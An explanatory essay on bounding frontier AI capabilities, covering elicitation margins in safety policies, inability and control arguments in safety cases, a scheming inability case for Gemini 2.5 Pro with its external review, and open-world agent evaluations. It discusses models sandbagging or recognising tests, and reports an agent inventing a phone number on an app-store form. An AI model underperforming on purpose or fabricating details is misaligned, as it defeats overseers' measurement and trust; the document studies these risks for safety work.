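The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a sixfold buffer, meant to hold while the company scaled up training. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had no technique for predicting such a margin with confidence, and that in one domain it had relied on observations and rough predictions. The May 2025 version of the policy instead allowed the company to deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. But ruling this out was getting harder and depended on judgements more subjective than the company would like, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage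 by the model.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes resources in some of its thresholds. A model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A threshold for weapons development refers to a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, which Anthropic considers "realistic for real-world threat actors". Including resources makes the upper bound easier to interpret because it specifies whose resources the tests have to match.

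The European Union's code of practice for AI developers similarly requires signatories to use elicitation methods that match what potential misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute found that some developers reported flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 in tests related to weapons. Five attempts are few for ruling out a capability, because if all five fail on a question, the true success rate on that question could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. According to a companion survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. With the standard versions, evaluators might mistake a refusal for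 an inability.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 7 of 12 published policies covered elicitation. In its sample framework from November 2025, METR calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins" but does not specify how large the margins should be. METR suggests that smaller developers set conservative thresholds, use several scaffolds, and apply scaling laws to forecast how much more training would take a model past a threshold.

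### Inability arguments in safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) defines three types of argument. An inability argument is that the system can't cause the harm in question. A control argument is that the system could cause the harm, but safeguards will prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system won't try to cause it.

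Developers can support an inability argument directly, by testing whether a model can carry out the whole harmful task. They can also support it indirectly, by showing that the model lacks something the task requires. Google DeepMind took the indirect route in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It has two main steps:

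- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
- Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

Since the harm requires both abilities, the argument that the model can't cause it can still hold if one test result is wrong. If each result had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But if the errors had the same cause, such as the model performing below its ability on every test, the chance of both being wrong would stay near 10%.

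In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe spending about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the case. They praised it as unusually explicit about its reasoning. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model does badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. It also had not specified whether the system under assessment included scaffolds, long-term memory or tools, so a reader can't tell which resources the bound is supposed to cover.

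The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, with no concealment. An indirect inability argument can therefore fail even when its tests are accurate, if the harm doesn't require the ability they measure.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops the case further and relies mainly on control. It lists objections to the inability argument it inherits, including that both claims rest on the same method, that a model might recognise a test, and that the human scores used for comparison are noisy enough to reverse the result on two of five tasks. Many of these objections would defeat an inability argument used alone, and the paper finds a strong case for dropping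 the inability argument altogether. Anthropic's policy describes the same shift. It allows an early case against sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations", but Anthropic expects a later one to include monitoring, restrictions on models and evidence about their tendencies.

### Open-world evaluations

A better lower bound can at least show that an upper bound is out of date. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose giving agents a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, and studying the logs closely instead of computing a score over hundreds of short tasks. People may step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The researchers describe this as measuring an agent's "upper bound", meaning its best performance, but in the terms used here, a success raises the lower bound.

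In the first experiment, researchers asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth time, the agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details it had received earlier, but it then found a usable key by itself. An automated benchmark might have recorded a failure at any of these points, but none of them shows that the agent couldn't build or publish an app.

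The logs contained details that were not visible from the outcome. The agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and almost all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent changed its method without being asked and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Later users may therefore pay far less than the first success cost, which matters for any bound that depends on price.

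Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were evaluating it. This doesn't weaken the evidence from a success, since the app is in the store either way. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because the agent might have deliberately underperformed.

A single run reveals little about reliability. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, and one failure would have ruled out only rates above 95%. Repeating such experiments is expensive. An earlier project, in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, cost about $20,000, so a benchmark of a hundred tasks on that scale, with five runs each, would cost about $10 million.

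### Bounds for realistic resources

Safety decisions need a bound on what a model can do with the resources of the people who might actually use or misuse it. Anthropic's threshold for a team with millions of dollars is of this kind. The bound doesn't need to cover unlimited resources, because with those even a program that types at random would eventually write any text, and nobody concludes that such a program is dangerous.

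This reply seems right for tokens, attempts and the cost of retraining. Evaluators can estimate what a given group could afford, test somewhat beyond it and add a margin. But the bound applies only to a particular group and period, so it needs an expiry date. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to justify how long a safety case stays valid, and note that developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the Gemini case relies on the model lacking. The estimate also has to cover what people share, since one well-funded group can develop a scaffold that others then use for almost nothing.

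Increasing the evaluation budget doesn't help with sandbagging, because a model that can detect tests could fail them at every realistic budget and still succeed in use. An upper bound on such a model's capability needs other evidence, such as results from fine-tuning it, adding noise or inspecting the network.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the whole curve of performance against computation and document their choices about feedback and repeated submissions. They also recommend comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. If a curve is still rising at the largest budget, they support treating the result as only part of what the model can achieve, citing work by Epoch AI, METR and others. They think both ends of the curve matter, because results at large budgets show what well-funded groups could do and results at small budgets show what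 almost anyone could. For open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to define the ability they are testing, do trial runs, monitor the agent as it works, record every intervention, publish the logs and report costs.

A careful bound is more specific than "the model cannot do X". Evaluators might report that the model failed in all 60 runs with a named scaffold and up to 10 million tokens per run, which puts its success rate in that setup below about 5%. They would add that few runs ran out of tokens, that fine-tuning on a stated number of examples didn't help, and that they will test again if the cost of a run falls tenfold or someone publishes a better scaffold.
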